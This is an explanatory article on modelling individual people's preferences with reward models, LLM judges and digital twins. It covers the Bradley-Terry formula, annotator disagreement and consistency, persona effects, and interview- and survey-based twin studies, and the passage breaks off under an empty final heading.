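# Modelling one person's preferences and values, and using a language model as a personal judge

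## What it means to model one person's preferences

A personalised preference model predicts what one particular person would choose, approve or answer, whereas most of the models behind today's chatbots predict what people in general would. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a public dataset in which annotators disagreed over two answers to the same question, whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Answer A is a 356-word response with a numbered list of considerations. Answer B says, in 53 words, roughly that it depends on the person.

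Suppose three people compare the two answers. Anna has never bought jewellery and prefers A because it gives her some guidance. Ben also prefers A because he likes to see the reasoning. Carla prefers B because she already knows what A explains and doesn't want to scroll. None of them is making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements of this sort and found that length, technical level, an unclear prompt and similar factors played a part in over 75% of them.

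### From preference pairs to a reward model

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. That skill alone does not make it helpful, so developers fine-tune it, or continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

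The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write demonstration answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the response. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Human raters preferred the result to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

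The reward model turns scores into predictions through the Bradley-Terry formula, which is much older than language models:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the formula has no variable for the person choosing between them. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

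### What pooling the labels loses

Anna and Ben's labels favour A, and Carla's favours B. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), training on these labels minimises −2 log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d). Setting the derivative to zero gives sigmoid(d) = 2/3, so the trained model predicts A with probability 2/3 for everyone. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that, for a pair in the training data, an ordinary reward model's predicted preference equals the share of labels on each side. The paper calls this majority voting, though the prediction is a vote share and becomes a majority vote only when the system has to pick one answer. The system then picks A, which is the wrong choice for Carla on every pair where the three divide this way.

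A reward model of this kind, trained on everybody's labels together, is called a pooled reward model. Its prediction of 2/3 is off by a third for Anna and Ben and by two thirds for Carla, and Li and colleagues show that the minority's error grows with the size of the majority. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ideal end point of training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. Anna, Ben and Carla's labels produce a reward gap of log 2 between A and B, so a β of 5 multiplies the odds of A over B by 32, and a two-to-one preference can become a near-certain choice of A.

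Li and colleagues also ran the experiment, using Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They kept the ten workers who had labelled the most and replaced the real labels with simulated ones, so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. A model they trained without using the workers' identities agreed with the seven about 75% of the time and with the three about 25%, which is worse than chance. The paper's personalised training method agreed with each group about 90% of the time. Because the preferences were artificial, the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real people divide so cleanly.

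The vote-share result needs refining because real prompts have many possible responses, and one score per response cannot always match every pairwise vote. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves the same result for hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not given to the model, such as who provided them. Borda count and majority vote can favour different responses. If three of five people rank three answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by three votes to two, an average share of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the pooled model scores B highest. Halpern and colleagues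 describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. That is a reasonable way to choose for a group, but it does not show what Carla wants.

Reward models in use may be cruder than the theory. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards the 2/3 and leaves a plain "A". In MultiPref, the dataset with the necklace question, two experts label each pair, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026) they disagree 50.1% of the time, so the label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority votes and on every individual label, then tested them on new pairs. Even the models trained on every label favoured one response about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed. The mathematical result about vote share applies to pairs the model has already seen, but in use the model has to score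 new ones.

There is still a decent case for pooling people's preferences. Li and colleagues grant that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety. Ouyang and colleagues tested the assumption by training reward models on four fifths of their labellers and predicting the preferences of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the 72.4% for labellers whose judgments were in the training data. But the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect differences of taste, inattention or both. They were also labelling prompts that other people wrote, and had to guess what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers.

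Personalisation adds one variable to the reward formula. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary score as r(x, y), for prompt x and response y, and the personalised score as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. A personalised reward model can therefore give the same answer a high score for Anna and a low one for Carla. When everyone agrees which of two responses is better, u adds nothing, so Dong and colleagues hold that personalisation is worthwhile only for tasks on which people disagree a lot.

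### Choices, answers and values

A model might predict several different things called "preferences". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls "human preferences" a blanket term that hides conflicting desires, and the term is imprecise even when applied to one person. Carla's pick of B over A is a choice between responses. If she tells a survey whether she likes chatbots to be brief, that is an answer to a question. If she puts tradition above novelty in both gifts and careers, that is a value.

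A person's choices and their answers to questions can disagree. A choice depends on the options offered. As Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, people cannot select a view that never appears among the candidates. Carla may have chosen B only as the least bad option. When people answer questions about their own standards, their accounts may not match what they do. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that experts' explicit criteria and reasons did not fully capture the scores they gave. So a model that predicts Carla's survey answers perfectly might still pick the wrong response for her.

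Values are meant to hold across situations, so they are attractive for predicting a person's choices in new ones. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. Each participant reads 57 short descriptions of people and rates from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. The researchers average the ratings for each value and subtract the participant's overall average, so that the profile shows which values matter more or less to that person relative to the rest. They then steer a language model towards whichever of the person's values bear on the request. They state explicitly that they are not trying to predict the person's choices, so success at their task would not be evidence that a model can. Conversely, a model may find a hidden dimension that predicts Carla's choices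 well, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that it need not correspond to any stable value of hers.

### A person and a demographic group

Many studies described as personalisation give a language model a persona, a text description of a person that lists their age, gender, ethnicity and politics. These traits describe a group the person belongs to. Suppose 60% of women of Carla's age and politics prefer the long answer. A model that outputs 60% for each of them is exactly right about the group but doesn't distinguish Carla from the others. If it must choose one answer, it chooses the long one for all of them and is wrong for 40%.

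A model can also predict a population's choices correctly while being wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps these rates still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population. They treat the individual as a separate target from the population or the subgroup, since success with one does not establish success with another. Besides demographics, a persona can include facts about the individual, such as survey answers or a description in the person's own words, but how much these add has to be tested.

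### A language model as judge

A reward model needs thousands of labels. An easier method is to show a general language model the prompt and both responses and ask which is better, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of it, in which the judge compares two responses, grades a single response, or grades with a reference solution. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

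Those results are for 2023 models, and the same study found faults in the models' judgments. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. When they padded answers by restating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 9%. The usual way to handle order bias is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a changed verdict as a tie. Bias toward longer answers is harder to correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that it varies between model families, so a correction that suits one provider's model may not suit another's. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats the agreement figure as support for using such judges to screen outputs, but says it does not establish that they are reliable in every domain or at every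 level of risk.

The 85% also has less to do with individuals than it seems to. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that the judge and a randomly selected human agree on a randomly selected question. In the necklace example, a judge that sides with the majority picks A, so it agrees with a random member of the trio two times in three. Two random members agree with each other only one time in three, because Carla differs from both others. The judge therefore agrees with the humans more often than they agree with each other, without knowing anything about any of them. GPT-4's lead over the experts could have arisen the same way, and Zheng and colleagues themselves interpret it as closeness to the majority.

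A personal judge is a language model asked which response one particular person would prefer. This changes the wording of the request. *P-GenRM* (2026), for instance, prompts the model for a rationale that explains the user's preference, along with the number of the better response. The right answer is now what Carla picks rather than what most people would pick, so only her own labels can show whether the judge is right. The judge also needs information about her. Without it, the judge will probably fall back on a general notion of quality. If that notion favours longer responses, the bias would go unnoticed with Anna and Ben but contradict Carla's choice nearly every time.

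A model of Carla therefore has to predict her better than the pooled prediction, which is the average of everyone else. If it can, the next questions are what data it needs, such as her age and politics, an hour's interview, or fifty of her past choices, and whether its predictions are good enough to act on. How good they must be depends on the decision, because a wrong guess about the length of a reply wastes a few seconds of her time, while a wrong guess about her vote means she loses it.

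## Measuring how far people differ and how steady each person is

A model of Carla can outperform a prediction pooled across people only if her choices differ from other people's in a consistent way. If she picks the short answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday for no reason anyone could record, no model will predict her well. Researchers can measure both disagreement between people and each person's steadiness before they train a model, but they have measured disagreement far more often because few preference datasets ask the same person the same question twice.

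Dong and colleagues call a preference pair contested when at least one person's choice differs from the rest, and highly contested when at least 30% of people disagree with the majority. The share of contested items rises with the number of people who label each one, because each extra person might disagree, and with the number of options. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn and all five agreed on only about 25% of items, but they had more than two labels to choose from, so the figure is not comparable with one for preference pairs.

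Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. To measure it, a researcher shows Carla some pairs that she judged days ago, hides her earlier choices and counts the matches. Dong and colleagues cite 0.7 to 0.9 as a desirable range for survey reliability and suggest that people's consistency in preference labels probably does not exceed 0.9. The comparison is loose because the survey figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to the items of one questionnaire correlate, not how often someone repeats a choice.

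### How much room there is

Room for personalisation is the gap between the accuracy of a pooled model and the best accuracy any model of the individual could achieve. Dong and colleagues use the person's consistency as the upper limit. Suppose a pooled model correctly predicts 65% of a person's choices between two options, and the person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again. By this measure the room is 15 percentage points, but it may be larger, depending on how the person's inconsistency is spread across the choices.

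Suppose first that every pair is equally noisy. On each one the person makes their usual choice with probability p, whatever they did last time. They repeat themselves either by making the usual choice twice or by making the unusual one twice, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p ≈ 0.887. A model that always predicts the usual choice therefore matches about 89% of the person's labels. It does better than the person's own retest because a retest compares two labels that both wobble, while the model's prediction stays put.

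Suppose instead that the person has firm preferences on some pairs and chooses at random on the others. Repeated random choices match half the time, so a consistency of 80% means that 60% of the pairs are firm and 40% are random (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). A perfect model predicts all the firm choices and half of the random ones, so its accuracy is also 80%. Every other mixture of firm and shaky choices falls between these two cases, so the room for improvement is between 15 and 24 points. In general, if a person's consistency on two-way choices is c, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between c and (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

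This arithmetic treats the two sittings as independent. If the person remembers their earlier answers, the retest overstates their steadiness. If their taste changed in between, the retest understates how well a model could have predicted their first answers.

Normalised accuracy, a model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, is easy to misread. The perfect model in the equal-noise case scores 0.887 / 0.8 = 1.11, so 1 is not the maximum, and a model that scores 1 hasn't necessarily captured everything. The pooled model scores 0.65 / 0.8 = 0.81 even though it has no information about the person.

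On real surveys too, always guessing the most common answer scores well. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Someone who always guessed the most common answer in the sample would be right 59.3% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.75 (59.3/79.5). A normalised accuracy of 0.8 on that survey would therefore be only a little better than ignoring the individual.

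### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues applied their measures to three datasets that researchers use to train and compare personalised reward models.

| Dataset | People | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Each person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5, real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

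The disagreement in P-SOUPS is by design. The dataset defines opposite preferences on three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), combines them into personas, and contains responses generated to suit the different combinations. Its 100% disagreement rate is useful for checking whether a training method can separate conflicting tastes at all, but it isn't an estimate of how often people disagree.

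In Personal-LLM each "person" is a reward model. Dong and colleagues use eight of them, while the original paper, *PersonalLLM* (2024), selects ten and creates further users by taking weighted sums of their scores. In the set of eight, 87% of pairs are contested but only 16% are highly contested, so usually only one or two users dissent. One simulated user agrees with the majority on just 33% of pairs. It therefore dissents on roughly three quarters of the contested pairs, so much of the apparent diversity comes from this one outlier.

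TL;DR, which has paired summaries of Reddit posts like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, is the only one of the three datasets with real people. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had labelled the most. They list these annotators' consistency as a question mark because nobody measured it, and knowing it could change what the other figures mean. For example, five people with identical tastes would still disagree on many pairs if each repeated 80% of their choices and all labelled every pair. If every pair were equally noisy, each person would pick the option they all prefer with probability p ≈ 0.887. All five would then agree with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 0.55, so 45% of pairs would be contested and 10% highly contested. If they instead always made the same choice on 60% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, about 38% would be contested and 25% highly contested.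 In both cases, each person would agree with the majority 88% or 89% of the time.

The real figures are 49%, 27% and 81–87%. So if the TL;DR annotators were about as unsteady as these imaginary ones, noise could account for most of their disagreement, and a personalised model would have little to learn. Nearly all the training methods that Dong and colleagues compared performed about equally well on this dataset, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

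### Why simulated people are steadier than real ones

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also uses reward models as stand-ins for people. For prompt x, simulated user k prefers response y to y′ whenever r_k(x, y) > r_k(x, y′). Because a reward model is a fixed function, the same prompt and responses always get the same label. Each simulated user is therefore 100% consistent, a personal model could reach 100% accuracy, and every disagreement between two users is a lasting difference in taste. None of this holds for human annotators, so results on such data are likely to overstate how well personalisation works.

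Language models that play a persona, another kind of simulated user, can be very unsteady. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) asked such judges to compare outputs in both orders. In one comparison, 49.4% of the judgments changed with the order, and 73.4% did after the persona's description was paraphrased.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of research on why people answer inconsistently. Some people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that the same respondents' answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next, and researchers have called such answers non-attitudes. Other people have relevant concerns but form a preference on the spot from whatever is on their mind. Anna might favour the long necklace answer when she thinks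 about its reasoning, and the short one when she is reading on her phone. A model could learn something from Anna's labels, such as that she picks the long answer 75% of the time, but it has nothing to learn from a non-attitude, however many labels it gets.

### What people do when they judge a chatbot's answer twice

PRISM is the best-known dataset that links individuals to their judgments of chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant first gave demographic details, described their values, and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. They also rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. They then held up to six conversations with a pool of 21 language models, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial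 issue. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

PRISM records what people say they want, who they are and which answers they like. How important participants said a quality was in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had influenced their choice of model. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people seldom rated the same answer, so researchers cannot directly calculate the share of pairs that people disagree on, as they can with TL;DR.

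Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person happened to rate two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of their own cases, far above the overall 20%, so a few more consistent people must have supplied many of the cases.

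These figures are a risky guide to how consistently people would make the same choices on a retest. A person who scores everything 20 points lower the second time may still rank the answers in the same order. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting might score lower next to a better one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise within each person's ratings.

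Dropping inconsistent annotators can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, and found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

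*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested more directly whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written with access to facts about them and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

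The earlier formula gives a ceiling between 68% and 80% for a consistency of 68%. This estimate is rough, because a simple 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%, even before accounting for the fact that all the labels came from ten people. The researchers also chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people may be less consistent when the answers are more alike.

The same paper shows how normalised accuracy can mislead by hiding room for improvement. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, against a retest rate of 73.9% for preferences of that strength, giving a normalised accuracy of 0.99. But a retest rate of 73.9% allows an accuracy ceiling as high as 85%, so the model could still gain up to 12 points.

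People are steadier in some kinds of judgment than in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point, although agreement between annotators on overall similarity was low. A personalised model needs people to be consistent in this way and to differ from one another. But these annotators were judging similarity, and the 68% figure suggests that preferences are less stable.

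Tastes may also drift over longer periods. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and found that a model adapted to each person's old ratings had only a marginal advantage over one trained on everyone's. The advantage could be small because there was little room for personalisation, because people changed over the two years, or because the training method was weak.

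### How much a persona explains

Even if the differences between people are stable, the facts a developer has about them may not show what those differences are. OpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers, is often used to test this. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. It includes each respondent's answers and demographic details. Thousands of people answered the same carefully worded questions, so disagreement is easy to measure. But OpinionQA contains opinions rather than choices between chatbot responses, and it has only one answer per person per question, so it can't be used to estimate how consistent each person is. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare language models with 60 demographic groups, not with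 individuals.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how far personal details account for people's judgments. They used ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that predicts ratings from persona variables such as age and gender and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. The regression gives each text its own baseline, so that differences between texts aren't counted as differences between annotators.

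Persona variables, such as a person's background and politics, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in how people rated texts, for example how polite they found an email. Differences between the texts explained up to about 70%, and neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%. In a US election survey, by contrast, persona variables explained 72% of the variance in how people voted for president in 2012.

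The low figures do not show that people have similar tastes. The regression includes only linear effects and no interactions, so it probably understates how much the variables could explain. The unexplained variation may reflect personality, beliefs and experience, which Hu and Collier mention, as well as inconsistency in each person's ratings. Repeated ratings would be needed to tell how much of this variation is steady enough to predict.

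Hu and Collier then gave language models the persona variables and asked them to predict individual ratings. The gains were modest and uneven. On one toxicity dataset, adding the persona raised GPT-4's average error on a five-point scale from 0.70 to 0.74 but lowered Llama-2-70b's from 1.70 to 0.91. Persona variables explained only 3% of the variance in that sample, so Llama's improvement probably came more from the fuller prompt than from facts about the annotators. Across datasets, personas helped most where people disagreed often but only slightly.

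In a further test on the election survey, the models' predictions improved as the persona variables became more informative. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as in most of the rating datasets, the persona was almost useless. The models were from 2023, but a better model cannot extract information that a persona doesn't contain. The latest version of the study by Park and colleagues uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of survey answers, barely more than the 59.3% matched by always choosing the most common answer.

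A person's own labels are a more direct source, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a check that needs no retest. It fits one scoring rule to Carla's labels, another to a randomly chosen user's and a third to everyone's, then tests all three on held-back pairs of Carla's. If her own rule predicts her choices better than the other user's rule does, her labels contain something individual that carries over to new pairs, which pure noise would not do. Her rule is worth using only if it also predicts better than the pooled one, which is harder because the pooled rule is fitted to far more labels. If it fails, Carla may have no steady preferences of her own, or she may have supplied too few labels to reveal them. Asking her to judge some of the same pairs again would help to tell which.

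## Predicting a person's answers from surveys and interviews

Demographics predict one person's answers poorly, so researchers have tried giving models far more information about each person, such as hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview. A digital twin is a language model given extensive data about one real person so that it can answer new questions as that person would.

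To build a twin of Carla, a researcher interviews her, puts the transcript in a model's prompt, adds a question and instructs the model to answer as Carla would. Carla answers the same question herself, and the researcher compares the two answers. This basic version involves no retraining, so Ben's twin is the same model with Ben's transcript in the prompt. Repeating this for many people and questions produces a grid of paired answers. Researchers have computed a score from this grid in different ways, which is partly why they disagree about whether twins work.

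### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues first published their study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, with twins that ran on GPT-4o. The latest version adds twins that run on Claude Opus 5.5. Each of the 1,052 participants talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, an interview study of life in the United States. The script has 99 questions, on topics from the participant's life story to last month's biggest expenses, and GPT-4o added about 82 follow-up questions per interview. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, and played economic games for real money.

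The researchers compared five kinds of data in the prompt. The table shows how often the twin chose exactly the same answer as the person on 150 survey questions, with normalised accuracy in brackets. When the prompt included survey answers, the researchers left out the ones the twin had to predict.

| Data in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
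| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes GPT-4o results of 0.83 and 0.86 from an earlier version, compared with 0.74 for demographics. The demographic figure is 0.71 in the latest version.

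The best twin in the table has a normalised accuracy of 0.92, but always guessing the most common answer already scores 0.75 on this survey. The twin closes two thirds of the gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about four points whatever the prompt contained. Switching to the newer model improved the twin with both interview and survey answers by only 0.2 points more than the demographic twin, a difference that could easily be chance. So the newer model is better at guessing how people answer, but not clearly better at using what sets one person apart from another.

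The interview's content matters more than its length or wording. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, and to 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary.

The interview twin gets some of its answers from the transcript. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether the transcript stated or implied the person's answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which almost certainly means that person has no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Accordingly, interviews predicted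 facts better than survey answers did, while survey answers predicted most attitudes better. The interview twin still beat the demographic twin by 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, so lookup and easy inference don't explain its whole advantage.

The data had little bearing on how people played the economic games. In one game, a participant decides how much money to share with another player. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic twins, 0.29 for the twins with interview and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

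### Nineteen new studies

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, relies on surveys alone. Its 2,058 US participants answered over 500 questions in four waves, which took about 145 minutes in all. More than half the questions come from personality tests, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, well-known biases in judgment, and prices. Language-model twins prompted with these answers scored 72% on held-back questions, which is 88% of the participants' own test-retest consistency.

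That result comes from the summary in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which reports a much larger test, often called the Columbia mega-study. Toubia is a co-author. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on topics including hiring by algorithm, online privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They preregistered 164 outcomes, meaning they published in advance what they would measure. They then had GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answer the same questions with varying amounts of data in the prompt.

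| Data in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to the 500-odd questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures closeness rather than exact matches. It is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If Carla answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. The measure is forgiving, since a machine that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale.

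Twin-2K-500's 72% is also a closeness score. The twins in the mega-study scored slightly higher, but Peng and colleagues call their performance underwhelming because they also tested demographics alone, which the earlier study had not done. Adding the other answers raised the score by 0.002, a gain well within chance (p = 0.37).

The researchers calculated the correlation separately for each outcome, to see whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Using all the personal data raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so the data helped to tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The model scored above zero even without personal data, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences.

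The choice of model doesn't explain the weak results. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with its randomness set to zero. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better, but it would have to make better use of the personal data, not just guess the typical answer better.

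### Why the studies seem to conflict

Park and colleagues also reported correlations much higher than 0.197, but they calculated them differently. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate three statements about chatbots from 1 to 7, and all three have the same twin, which contains no information about any of them.

| A chatbot should... | Anna | Ben | Carla | Everyone's twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| be accurate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
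| be brief | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| use emoji | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One way to calculate the correlation is to read down a column and compare one person's three answers with their twin's. This gives 0.94 for Anna, 0.94 for Ben and 0.93 for Carla. These correlations are high because everybody wants accuracy and hardly anybody wants emoji. The other way is to read along a row and compare all three people's answers to one question with their twins' answers. For brevity, all three twins give the same answer, so they don't show who wants it most and the correlation is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

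The same table shows how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. The shared twin's answer on brevity is off by 1 for Anna, 2 for Ben and 2 for Carla. Suppose three personalised twins answer 5, 4 and 7 instead. They are off by 2, 2 and 1, so the total error is the same, but their correlation with the real answers is almost 1. They rank the three people correctly but exaggerate how much Anna and Ben care about brevity. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real question about feeling a lack of control, where full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlation is more useful for finding the keenest third of customers, since that depends on how they rank. Accuracy matters more when answering on Carla's behalf.

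The latest version of Park and colleagues' study reports both kinds of correlation for the economic games, and they rank the demographic and interview twins in opposite orders. Within one person and across the five games, the demographic twins score 0.56 and the interview twins 0.48. Across people and within one game, the demographic twins score 0.04 and the interview twins 0.11. The within-person correlation mostly measures whether a twin knows which games draw large amounts from everybody. Both kinds of twin do poorly on the across-person measure, given that participants' own choices two weeks apart correlate at 0.44.

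However, the way the correlation is calculated does not explain the whole conflict. On the General Social Survey, the twins with interview and survey answers reach across-person correlations of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes/no questions. These are latent correlations, which estimate the relationship between the attitudes behind the coarse answer options. They tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between these figures and 0.197.

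A more important difference is probably how closely the data in the prompt relate to the questions. Park and colleagues' survey twins predict a person's answers to the General Social Survey from that person's other answers to it, whereas the mega-study used personality tests and puzzles to predict, for example, how people feel about hiring algorithms. Both studies trained a conventional machine-learning model on other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which gives an idea of how much information the data hold. In Park and colleagues' study, this model reached 72.6% accuracy from survey answers and demographics, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. In the mega-study, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29, even after training on 650 participants.

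So the answers in Twin-2K-500 were also of little use to the conventional model in predicting the new outcomes. The surveys may have missed what drives people's opinions on these topics, or people may have answered unfamiliar questions inconsistently. The twins still did reasonably well. Their correlation matched that of a conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers, although the twins had seen none of those answers. Their accuracy matched that of a model trained on only about 75 people's answers.

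### Overlap and missing data

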